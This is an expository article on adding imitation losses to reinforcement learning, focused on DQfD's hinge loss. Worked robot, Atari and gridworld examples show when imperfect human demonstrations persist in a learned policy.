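# Combining an Imitation Loss with Reinforcement Learning, and the Assumption That Demonstrations Are Perfect

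## The two training signals and what a perfect demonstration would be

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a program to make a sequence of decisions. In imitation learning, the program copies recordings of a person or another program doing the task. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game playing among the uses of imitation learning. It also gives the usual reason for using it, which is that people often find it easier to show a behaviour than to write down a score that produces it.

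Many systems use both signals, either copying first and practising afterwards or doing both at once. This works well as long as the signals agree. They disagree when a recording contains a mistake, because the copying signal treats the recorded action as correct regardless of the score.

### A robot with a battery

Suppose a robot carries parcels to a van. Its *state* is what it observes before acting, which here is only whether its battery is full or low. It has two *actions*, carry and charge. Carrying a parcel earns a *reward* of 1, and charging earns 0. Carrying a parcel on a full battery leaves the battery low, and charging always leaves it full. If the robot carries a parcel on a low battery, it still delivers the parcel, but it is then stranded and the run ends.

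A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for every action. A good policy collects a large sum of discounted rewards: a reward *k* steps in the future counts for γ^k of its face value, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted future reward after taking action a in state s. If every later choice is the best one, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

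$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

With γ = 0.9, the robot's true value for carrying with a full battery is 5.26. With a low battery, the true value is 4.74 for charging and 1 for carrying. The *value gap* of a demonstration is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the demonstrated one. If a human operator demonstrates carrying with a low battery, the value gap is 4.74 − 1 = 3.74.

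If γ is 0.5 instead, the value of charging on a low battery drops to 0.75 while carrying is still worth 1, so the operator was right. Carrying is the better choice whenever γ is below about 0.62. The same recording can therefore be perfect or imperfect depending on the reward and the discount, and the standard copying losses contain neither.

### Learning from rewards

The robot doesn't know the true values at the start. It has estimates, and it improves them by making them consistent with one another. The *temporal-difference (TD) loss* measures the inconsistency after a single step:

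$$L_{TD} = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

Suppose the current estimates are 2 for carrying with a full battery, the better action in that state, and 0 for charging with a low one. The robot charges, earns nothing, and ends up with a full battery. The target for the charging estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the loss is (1.8 − 0)² = 3.24, and training moves the estimate from 0 towards 1.8. The true value is 4.74, so the target is also wrong, but it is closer than the current estimate.

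Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates an earlier estimate using a later one. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. Twenty-five minutes later, the commuter is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25 minutes. A TD method immediately shifts the original estimate from 30 minutes towards 50, whereas a method that learns only from final outcomes has to wait until the commuter gets home.

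Other methods adjust the policy directly. The *policy gradient*, in its simplest form, is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where J is the expected discounted reward of the policy π and G is the discounted reward that one run actually collected. In plain terms: run the policy, see how well it went, and make the actions in that run more probable in proportion to G. Practical versions usually subtract an estimate of what the policy would have earned anyway, often from a *critic* (a learned value function that judges a separate policy's actions), so that a disappointing run makes its actions less probable.

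Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that algorithms learning from rewards alone typically find a good policy only after millions of steps of very poor performance. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a data centre or a car on a road. Systems like these do tend to have logs of a previous controller, human or machine, doing the job reasonably well.

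### Learning from recordings

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, sometimes with rewards. *Behaviour cloning* treats it as an ordinary supervised dataset, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the correct label. The usual imitation loss is the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$L_{CE} = -\log \pi(a_E \mid s)$$

where a_E is the demonstrated action. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6.

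Lowering the cross-entropy over a recorded run means following Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), which is the policy gradient above with G replaced by 1 and the demonstrator's runs in place of the learner's. Cloning therefore treats every recorded run as if it had earned the same good score, which is how it assumes that demonstrations are perfect.

The *hinge loss*, also known as the large-margin loss, does a similar job for learners that store action values instead of probabilities. It requires the value of the demonstrated action to exceed the value of every other action by a fixed margin. In the form that Hester and colleagues use,

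$$L_{H} = \max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\,\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where ℓ(a_E, a) is zero for the demonstrated action and equals the margin for all others. The loss is zero once the demonstrated action leads by the margin.

Suppose the learner already has the robot's true values, and the margin is 1. If the operator charges on a low battery, the loss is zero, because charging is worth 3.74 more than carrying, which exceeds the margin. If the operator carries instead, the loss is 4.74, the value gap plus the margin. The learner is therefore penalized for having correct values, and the penalty grows with the size of the demonstrated mistake. Correct values can incur a smaller penalty even when the operator is right. On a full battery, carrying is worth only 0.53 more than charging, so the loss is 0.47.

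### Why copying alone falls short

Cloning does not use the rewards. The operator's recordings are the same whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5, so the clone is also the same, and it is optimal in one case and strands itself in the other. Foster and colleagues measure a clone by how far its reward falls short of the demonstrator's, and they state that the demonstrator can be any policy, optimal or not. Such a guarantee can show at most that the clone is about as good as the demonstrator.

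A clone can still outperform the operator by accident. Suppose an operator with a low battery charges seven times in ten and carries the other three. Starting from a full battery, that behaviour is worth 2.93, while a clone that always takes its most probable action will always charge and is worth 5.26. If the operator charges only three times in ten, a clone following the same rule always carries on a low battery and strands the robot the first time, for a value of 1.9 against the operator's 2.15. The rule removes occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones permanent, and the recordings alone don't show which kind they contain.

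The other weakness appears even when every demonstrated action is the best one. A clone trains on states that the demonstrator reached, and then acts in states that it reaches itself. One copying error can take it somewhere the recordings never went, where it is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this leads to a bound on the lost reward that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. If a clone disagrees with the demonstrator with probability ε on the states the demonstrator visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

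$$J_{cost}(\text{clone}) \le J_{cost}(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If the clone has a chance ε of making an error at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the remaining T−t+1 steps. With ε = 0.001, the average loss is 4.9 steps on a 100-step task and 18.8 on a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

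Researchers disagree about how often the loss is this bad in practice. Ross and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems do incur a quadratic loss. But Rajaraman and colleagues observe that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single recorded run. The example concerns a hypothetical learner with a given error rate rather than a given amount of data. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a given amount of data, cloning with the cross-entropy loss can achieve a loss that grows only linearly with task length, provided the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner uses one set of parameters for all time steps. The quadratic rate returns if the learner has to learn each time step separately. They also cloned policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game over a range of task lengths, scaling the total reward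 to be comparable, and the shortfall did not grow with length. The quadratic rate is therefore best read as a worst case, though a real one for tasks in which the learner cannot recover from a single mistake, like the robot's skipped charge.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives an equivalent result for discounted tasks without a fixed end. Its bound on the clone's shortfall grows with 1/(1−γ)², where 1/(1−γ) corresponds to the task length. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1−γ)² by a hundred.

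One remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action it should have taken, and training continues on the pooled data. If the expert can recover from any single wrong action with a bounded increase in loss, the learner's loss grows only linearly with T. But DAgger does not correct the expert's own mistakes, because the expert's labels are its only standard. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) notes that such interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about the loss that actions incur.

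Rewards address both weaknesses. They measure an action by its consequences, so a learner can find out that the demonstrator was wrong. A learner that collects rewards by acting also trains on the states it actually reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake.

### The combined objective

Most methods that use both signals minimise some version of

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda\, L_{IM}$$

L_RL is a reinforcement loss, such as the TD loss or the negative of the expected reward. L_IM is an imitation loss, such as cross-entropy or hinge. The *imitation weight* λ sets how strongly the imitation loss counts.

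Methods differ mainly in when each term is active. Under the sequential schedule, the learner imitates first and then uses reinforcement alone, with λ set to zero. AlphaGo, a Go program, followed this schedule, starting reinforcement from a policy trained on expert moves. The demonstrations then determine only the starting point, so enough practice can in principle erase their mistakes. Under the joint schedule, both terms stay active throughout. Hester and colleagues cite Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories (ADET), which adds a cross-entropy loss to Q-learning (TD learning of action values) from the outset. Their own system combines the two schedules. It applies both kinds of loss to demonstrations alone in a *pre-training phase*, then keeps the imitation loss on those demonstrations during the later *interaction phase*.

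The joint schedule protects good behaviour from noisy early rewards. But as long as λ is above zero, it also keeps training the policy to imitate wrong demonstrations, no matter how much evidence from the rewards counts against them.

### How demonstrations fail

The imitation term is harmless only if each recorded action is the best one available, given what the learner can observe of the state, and the recordings cover the states the learner will encounter. Real recordings fall short of this standard for several reasons, which need different fixes.

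The demonstrator may take a **worse action**, meaning one with a positive value gap, such as carrying on with a low battery when γ is 0.9. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) uses "teacher" instead of the customary "expert" because the role doesn't require expert knowledge. Rewards are the natural correction for a worse action, provided the learner tries the better one often enough to discover its value.

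A demonstrator's actions can be correct but impossible to imitate if they depend on information the robot lacks. Suppose the operator can read the exact charge, and has the robot carry at 20% but recharge at 5%. The robot's sensor reports "low" in both cases. Every recorded action is right, but a policy that receives only "low" can't reproduce them all, and the clone will sometimes carry at 5%. This breaks an assumption behind Foster and colleagues' main results, that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. ADET avoids the problem by using a trained agent as the demonstrator, with the same inputs and network design as the learner. Human demonstrators rarely match the learner this way. Rewards can teach the robot the best single response to "low", but they can't supply the exact charge.

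**Inconsistent demonstrators.** Two operators with different habits produce contradictory labels for the same state. Rajaraman and colleagues show that minimising the cross-entropy makes the learner reproduce the observed mix of actions, so a 70/30 split in the data becomes a 70/30 policy. With two actions, minimising the hinge loss alone makes the learner choose the majority action and give it the full margin. The learner cannot distinguish this case from the one with the hidden sensor reading, although a better sensor would fix only the latter.

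Demonstrations can be flawless but too few, leaving most states with no recorded action. The learner can only guess in those states. Skilled demonstrators can make this worse, because if they never get into trouble, their recordings don't show how to recover from it. For a task with S distinct states and N recorded runs of length T, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a policy cloned from a deterministic demonstrator falls short of the demonstrator by at most on the order of ST²/N. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case without knowing how actions change the state, even if it can query the demonstrator during training.

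## Atari games: a hinge loss added to Q-learning

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) adds a hinge loss to Q-learning. Hester and colleagues published it in 2017 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2018. Other researchers have since used it as a baseline and as a component of larger systems. For example, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses it as the learning algorithm in a system that also learns its reward from people. DQfD's original demonstrations are recordings of a person playing Atari 2600 video games. On several of these games, a program that learns from rewards alone eventually scores far more than the person did, so some of the recorded actions must be worse than the best available.

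The learner's state is the last four screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. The learner picks one of 18 actions, holds it for four frames, and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.99. It uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the screens and estimates the value of every action. A DQN stores its experience in a *replay buffer* as transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and trains on samples from the buffer. An older copy of the network computes the values used in the TD targets, so the targets don't change with every update. The baseline is Prioritized Dueling Double DQN, a strengthened DQN that uses no demonstrations.

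### The four losses

DQfD minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{TD} + \lambda_1 L_{10} + \lambda_2 L_{H} + \lambda_3 L_{reg}$$

| Loss | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD loss, L_TD | 1 | Makes each value consistent with the next reward and the value of the next state |
| Ten-step TD loss, L_10 | λ₁ = 1 | Does the same over ten steps, with ten rewards in the target |
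| Hinge loss, L_H | λ₂ = 1 | Puts the demonstrated action's value at least 0.8 above every other action's |
| L2 regularisation, L_reg | λ₃ = 0.00001 | Penalises large network weights, to limit overfitting to a small dataset |

The one-step loss is the TD loss from the robot example with double Q-learning added. The current network picks the best next action and the older copy estimates its value, which reduces the tendency to overestimate action values.

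The ten-step loss uses a longer target, with n = 10:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n},a)$$

A single update can now carry a reward back ten steps, which helps when there are few recordings. But this target also depends on the demonstrator's skill. An action's true value is defined by the best possible play from the next step onwards, whereas the ten rewards reflect what the person did. If the person makes a good move and then a costly mistake three steps later, the ten-step target lowers the value of the good move.

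Training begins with 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone. Then the learner starts to play, choosing its highest-valued action except on one step in a hundred, when it acts at random. Its own transitions go into the buffer, where new ones eventually overwrite old ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently. The hinge loss applies only to the demonstrations, while the other three losses apply to all transitions.

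How much the demonstrations matter during play depends on how often the learner samples them. DQfD gives each transition *i* a priority and samples it with a probability that rises with that priority:

$$p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon, \qquad P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

Here δ_i is the transition's most recent TD error, and α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling. The constant ε is larger for demonstrations, so they are sampled more often than self-generated transitions with the same error. Hester and colleagues intended this to set the ratio of demonstrations to self-generated transitions automatically. The sampling rate for demonstrations settled at a roughly constant level in most games and rose over time in the hardest ones, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, so the imitation loss is never phased out.

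### Why Q-learning on recordings alone fails

Hester and colleagues explain why the learner can't skip imitation and pre-train with only the TD losses, even though the demonstrations include rewards. The recordings cover a narrow part of the game and show only one action in most of the states they do cover. The network still outputs values for the other 17 actions in those states, but there is no data to make those values realistic.

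In *Breakout*, the player slides a bat to keep a ball in play. Suppose the demonstrator moves right in one state and keeps the bat still in the next, earning no reward for either action. In the second state, the network's values are 5 for moving left, 2 for staying still and 1 for moving right. The 2 is accurate because the recorded rewards support it, but the 5 comes only from the network's random starting weights.

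Q-learning sets the target for the first action from the highest value in the next state, which gives 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. If staying still is the best choice there, the target should be 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The action before that then gets a target of 0.99 × 4.95 = 4.90, and the error spreads back through the recording. During ordinary play, the learner would soon correct the error by moving left, finding that the move earned little, and lowering the estimate. In pre-training, the learner can't try any actions, and no recorded transition shows a move left from that state.

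The hinge loss fixes this. To compute it for the state in which the person stayed still:

1. Add the margin of 0.8 to every action except the demonstrated one. The values become 5.8 for left, 2 for staying still and 1.8 for right.
2. Take the largest, 5.8.
3. Subtract the demonstrated action's own value: 5.8 − 2 = 3.8.

Reducing this loss lowers the value of moving left and raises the value of staying still. The TD loss pulls the value of staying still back to 2, since the recording contains evidence for it, but nothing raises the value of moving left again. Both losses reach zero once staying still has a value of 2 and the other actions have values of at most 1.2. The target for the preceding action is then 1.98, the correct value.

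Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, explain the failure differently. A good player's recordings mostly contain good states, so Q-learning assigns high values to what they contain. But the recordings include only one action per state, so they can't show whether that action was good or whether any action would have done as well. The demonstrated action may therefore not get the highest estimated value, even if its own estimate is accurate. The hinge loss solves this problem too, because it compares actions directly.

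In both accounts, the hinge loss adds a guess that the recordings can't confirm, which is that the untried actions are worse. If moving left were really worth 3, pre-training would still push its estimated value down to 1.2 or below. Pre-training can't reveal the mistake, and play may be slow to reveal it, because a learner that acts at random one step in a hundred, with 18 actions to choose from, will pick any particular low-valued action about once in 1,800 visits to a state.

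### Where the objective came from

The combination of a hinge loss and a TD-like loss is four years older than DQfD, and its inventors designed it for imperfect experts. Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, added demonstrations to approximate policy iteration. That method alternates between estimating the action values of the current policy and switching to a policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state. They considered requiring every demonstrated action to lead by a margin of 1, but noted that this might be impossible, or undesirable if the expert wasn't optimal. So they allowed each demonstration *i* to miss the margin by an amount ξ_i ≥ 0, known as slack:

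$$Q(s_i,a_E) - \max_{a \neq a_E} Q(s_i,a) \;\ge\; 1 - \xi_i$$

With m demonstrations, each unit of slack adds α/m to the objective. The smallest slack allowed is the amount by which the demonstrated action misses the margin. This amount is the hinge loss, so the slack and penalty versions have the same objective. The demonstrations have no effect when α is zero, and the method becomes pure imitation as α grows without limit.

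Kim and colleagues tested the method, APID, on a simulated car that had to accelerate from 2 to 7 metres per second and hold that speed. In one test, the expert's actions were random half the time. Supervised copying did badly, while APID and ordinary policy iteration did well by using trial-and-error data. In another test, the expert's actions were random a quarter of the time. APID did better than both ordinary policy iteration and DAgger, which repeatedly collects labels from the expert and diverged as the bad labels accumulated.

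But Kim and colleagues set the weight on the expert loss, α/m, to 1 when the expert was optimal and to 0.01 when it wasn't. Some of APID's robustness may therefore come from the researchers matching the weight to the quality of the demonstrations. Their theory also favors a small α when there is far more trial-and-error data than expert data, because the guarantee then improves as α goes to zero.

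DQfD takes its hinge loss from a 2014 paper by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*. They objected that APID fits the values of the current policy, which may be very different from the expert's early in training, so the demonstrations distort those values. They instead fit the optimal values, using the Bellman equation with its maximum over next actions. A near-optimal expert roughly satisfies the margin constraints under those values, so the two parts of the objective are compatible.

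That argument needs a good expert, and Piot and colleagues state that the expert "can be considered optimal or near-optimal". A page later, however, they add slack to the constraints because the expert might be suboptimal, in which case an optimal policy might violate them.

Lakshminarayanan, Ozair and Bengio took a different route in 2016 with ADET, which replaces the hinge loss with cross-entropy. A DQN outputs values rather than probabilities, so a loss of this type first converts one into the other. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations*, use a loss equivalent to

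$$L = -\log \frac{e^{Q(s,a_E)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Unlike the hinge loss, the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. In the *Breakout* example, values of 1.2 for left, 2 for staying still and 1 for right give a hinge loss of zero, but the cross-entropy is still 0.60. Raising the value of staying still, the demonstrated action, to 4 reduces the cross-entropy to 0.10, although the true value is 2. Cross-entropy pushes the action values as far apart as possible, and Hester and colleagues suspect that this is why it combines badly with Q-learning.

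Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Pretrain Soft Q-Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations*, argue that accurate action values lead to a good policy, but adjusting the values until they reproduce an expert's choices doesn't make them accurate. The network may then generalise poorly to states outside the recordings. The same objection applies to the hinge loss, although it stops adjusting the values once the margin is met.

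### Results on 42 games

Hester and colleagues picked 42 Atari games at random and had a person play each one three to twelve times. This gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game, far fewer than the 30 million expert moves used to train AlphaGo. They tuned the settings informally on six games and then used the same settings, including an imitation weight of 1, for all 42.

DQfD scored higher than the baseline during the first million steps on 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline took 82 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat pure imitation on 39 games and, by the paper's count, outscored the person's best recorded game on 14. The table shows selected scores. The three programs' scores are averages over four runs, taken from the best window of three million steps.

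| Game | Person, worst to best | Imitation only | Baseline | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 17 to 79 | 3.5 | 275 | 308 |
| *Pong* | −12 to 0 | −20.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| *Road Runner* | 8,400 to 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| *Video Pinball* | 8,409 to 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |
| *Hero* | 35,155 to 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 32,300 to 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
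| *Private Eye* | 70,375 to 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| *Pitfall* | 3,662 to 47,821 | 183 | 0 | 57 |

The demonstrations help most in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are so rare that the baseline hardly ever finds one. The human demonstrator plays those games far better than the learner, and copying does little harm. Across all 42 games, though, DQfD's early lead often disappears. Its best-window score is below the baseline's on 22 games and above it on 20.

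*Pitfall* shows that the reward can be the problem, rather than the demonstrations. In an earlier version of the paper, Hester and colleagues reported that DQfD got worse at this game once it started to play. They blamed the combination of reward and discount, because the first positive reward is seven screens away. The learner makes about 15 decisions a second, so with γ = 0.99 a reward one minute ahead is discounted to roughly 0.01% of its value, and the demonstrator's long route to the treasure is rated hardly better than standing still.

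Hester and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert* to see which mattered. Without the hinge loss, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about untried actions. Removing the ten-step loss lowered the initial scores nearly as much. In a similar test on *Private Eye* in the earlier version of the paper, a learner pre-trained without the hinge loss never recovered. Removing the TD loss from pre-training lowered scores only at first, because the learner could still turn its imitation of the person into usable values during play.

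They also compared DQfD with three other ways of giving demonstrations to a DQN: Replay Buffer Spiking, Human Experience Replay and ADET. Replay Buffer Spiking only puts the demonstrations in the buffer at the start. Human Experience Replay keeps mixing them into the training batches, but without an imitation loss. All three received the same demonstrations, prioritised sampling and ten-step returns, and all three did worse than DQfD on both games. ADET, the only one of the three with an imitation loss, came closest, and the other two were far behind. On these games, having some imitation loss matters more than which one it is. The person greatly outscored the baseline on both games, so the comparison gives little evidence of what an imitation loss does when the demonstrations are poor.

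### Does DQfD assume perfect demonstrations?

In later papers, Gao and colleagues write that methods like DQfD "presume near-optimal demonstrations", and Zhang and colleagues go further, saying that DQfD assumes the expert is the global optimum. A table of earlier methods in *Search-Based Adversarial Estimates for Improving* (2025) also lists DQfD as assuming an optimal expert.

Hester and colleagues made no such claim. They had in mind logs from a previous controller that performs "reasonably well", and they presented their results on weak demonstrations as a strength. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) uses the same hinge loss and states that its expert need not be optimal. Its learner outperformed the expert on four tasks.

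*Breakout* is the best evidence on this side. The human demonstrator's best score was 79, far below the baseline's 275, yet DQfD reached 308. The evidence from *Pong* is more mixed. The demonstrator didn't win a single game, but DQfD still learned to win comfortably. In the earlier version of the paper, DQfD was ahead of a plain DQN for the first 58 million frames. In the later study, however, its best score was 10.7, well below the baseline's 16.7.

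The clearest cases of imperfect demonstrations are the 12 games on which the baseline outscored the demonstrator's best score. DQfD beat the baseline on six of these and lost on six. On the other 30 games, it won on 14 and lost on 16. If weak demonstrations did serious lasting damage, DQfD should do noticeably worse on the 12 games than on the other 30, but it doesn't. This is only a rough check, because DQfD also differs from the baseline in its pre-training and L2 regularisation, either of which could affect the final score.

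A low score is also a poor measure of how many recorded actions are wrong. A *Breakout* player can make sensible moves for minutes and then lose the ball through one slow reaction, in which case nearly all of the labels in the recording are fine. Once the learner plays better than the person, it spends much of its time in positions the person never reached, which have no labels. The hinge loss can then affect its choices only because the network tends to respond similarly to similar screens.

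*Road Runner* is a better test because good play there looks different from human play. Hester and colleagues found that a DQN learns to exploit the scoring in a way that a person wouldn't. In the earlier version of the paper, DQfD beat the human player but never matched the DQN's final score. In the later version it came close, scoring 50,200 against the DQN's 51,688. Hester and colleagues also varied the share of demonstrations in the training batches on *Freeway*, which a DQN learns quickly anyway, and the learner improved faster when the share was smaller. Both results fit the idea that demonstrations can hold back a learner that no longer needs them, although the final gap in *Road Runner* was small.

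A simplified calculation shows when the hinge loss would preserve a mistake. Return to the *Breakout* state where the person stayed still, an action worth 2, and suppose that the learner has now tried moving left and found it to be worth 3. Let x be the network's value for staying still and y its value for moving left. If training samples the two transitions equally often, and only the one-step TD loss and the hinge loss apply, the learner minimises

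$$(x-2)^2 + (y-3)^2 + \lambda_2\,(y + 0.8 - x)$$

as long as the last bracket is positive. The solution is x = 2 + λ₂/2 and y = 3 − λ₂/2. With DQfD's weight of 1, both values come out at 2.5, so a true gap of 1 disappears entirely. If moving left were worth only 2.5, its value would settle at 2, and the learner would go on copying the mistake. If it were worth 5, its value would settle at 4.5 and the learner would move left. With the weight of 0.01 that Kim and colleagues used for imperfect experts, any gap above 0.01 would be enough.

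More experience also helps. If training samples the learner's own move to the left ten times as often as the demonstration, the value of moving left settles at 2.95 instead of 2.5, and the learner corrects the mistake. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the real system also has a ten-step loss and a network that shares weights across states. But they show that the critics are partly right. DQfD can overrule a demonstration when the evidence is strong enough, so it doesn't need perfect ones to work. But its hinge loss treats every recorded action as the best one, and small mistakes can survive indefinitely.

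As in the robot's full-battery case, the hinge loss can also penalise correct values when the demonstrated action is right. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which several well-performing policies agreed at critical moments and differed elsewhere, which suggests that in many states several actions are about equally good. The distortion usually does no harm in those states, because it doesn't matter which of two equally good actions the learner picks.

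Zhang and colleagues directly compared DQfD on four Atari games with their own method, which stops using the demonstrations once pre-training ends. The demonstrations, about 40,000 steps per game, came from a trained agent whose play was clearly imperfect on three of the games. DQfD learned very quickly during pre-training but adapted less well afterwards than their method. This result fits the concern about a permanent imitation loss, but the demonstrations did not include rewards, which DQfD was designed to use.

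DQfD has no information about which demonstrations are good. In *Pitfall*, one recorded game scored 3,662 and another 47,821, and the hinge loss gives the actions in both the same weight. Ape-X DQfD, a successor described in *Observe and Look Further* (2018), uses score as a crude quality label. It applies the imitation loss only to the highest-scoring recorded game, while the other losses still use all of them. It also replaces the automatic sampling ratio with a fixed one. Chen and colleagues limit the imitation loss differently, by requesting a demonstration only when the learner's action-value estimates are unusually uncertain.

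Neither change identifies a bad action within a good game. The Atari recordings don't show which actions were mistakes, so the study can't measure how many of the person's mistakes the learner kept. Gao and colleagues made this measurable by building a gridworld with a known better path and deliberately corrupting driving data.

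## A gridworld with two paths: how a wrong demonstration survives training

Gao and colleagues built Toy Minecraft, a gridworld small enough that the one bad decision is known in advance. It has grass and water, like the commercial game, but shares little else with it.

The learner starts on the left of the grid and has to reach a goal. Its state is its coordinates, and its actions are moving up, down, left and right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and stepping into water ends the run. Only two paths lead to the goal, and discounting makes the shorter one better because its reward arrives sooner.

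All the demonstrations follow the longer path. Gao and colleagues used them to train DQfD and their own Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), a reinforcement learning method with no imitation loss. Both methods used a table with a separate value for every location and action, which ruled out errors from confusing one location with another.

After pre-training, both methods followed the longer path because the demonstrations contain no information about the shorter one. Both then practised in the gridworld, where NAC found the shorter path but DQfD stayed on the longer one. Gao and colleagues attribute DQfD's failure to switch to its imitation loss, which keeps it from moving away from its original solution.

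That can't be the whole explanation, because DQfD can override a demonstration when the value gap is large enough. Whether it does also depends on the imitation weight and how often the learner tries the better action.

### A calculation for one fork

The following example is not from Gao and colleagues' paper. Suppose a path forks into two one-way branches, with the goal 4 steps away on the short branch and 8 on the long one. The agent receives a reward of 1 on the last step, and γ is 0.9, so the short branch is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the long one 0.9⁷ = 0.478. The demonstrator takes the long branch, which is worth 0.251 less.

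Treat these two values as fixed TD targets, and let w₁ and w₂ be the amounts of evidence for the short and the long branch, meaning how often training samples each action. With DQfD's margin of 0.8, the learner minimises

$$w_1\,(Q_{short}-0.729)^2 + w_2\,(Q_{long}-0.478)^2 + \lambda\,(Q_{short}+0.8-Q_{long})$$

as long as the last bracket is positive. The squared errors pull each estimate towards its target, and the pull weakens as the estimate gets closer. The hinge loss pushes the two estimates apart with a constant force, however wrong they become. The forces balance at

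$$Q_{short} = 0.729 - \frac{\lambda}{2w_1}, \qquad Q_{long} = 0.478 + \frac{\lambda}{2w_2}$$

The long branch therefore keeps the higher estimate whenever

$$\text{value gap} \;<\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{1}{w_1}+\frac{1}{w_2}\right)$$

If these formulas would put the long branch more than 0.8 ahead, the hinge loss falls to zero when the lead reaches 0.8, and the long branch still wins. The margin doesn't appear in the condition for the long branch to win, so reducing the margin shrinks the lead without changing the winner.

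| Imitation weight λ | Evidence for short, w₁ | Evidence for long, w₂ | Estimate for short | Estimate for long | Branch chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.478 | Short |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.629 | 0.578 | Short |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.978 | Long |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.679 | 0.978 | Long |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.679 | 0.528 | Short |
| 0.01 | 1/400 | 1 | −0.319 | 0.481 | Long |
| 0.001 | 1/400 | 1 | 0.529 | 0.479 | Short |

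With all weights equal to 1, the estimates are 0.229 and 0.978, so the wrong branch scores much higher. The right-hand side of the condition is then 1. No value gap can exceed 1 in a game whose only reward is 1, so the reward could never outweigh a demonstration, however bad. If the goal's reward were 10, the gap would be 2.51 and the learner would take the short branch. Whether an imitation weight of 1 is strong or weak therefore depends on the size of the rewards.

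More evidence for the short branch isn't enough by itself. In the fourth row, training samples the short branch ten times as often, and the estimate for that branch is nearly right. But the hinge loss still raises the long branch's estimate by 0.5, twice the value gap. The learner also needs to take the long branch often enough in its own runs to learn that it is worth only 0.478.

### Why rare exploration makes it worse

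The last two rows are closer to how DQfD trains. Its exploration rate is 0.01 and there are four moves to choose from, so it tries any particular alternative about once in 400 visits. Setting w₁ to 1/400 makes the right-hand side of the condition about 200 times λ, so the mistake survives at any imitation weight above roughly 0.00125. The weight Kim and colleagues use for imperfect experts, 0.01, would be about eight times that threshold.

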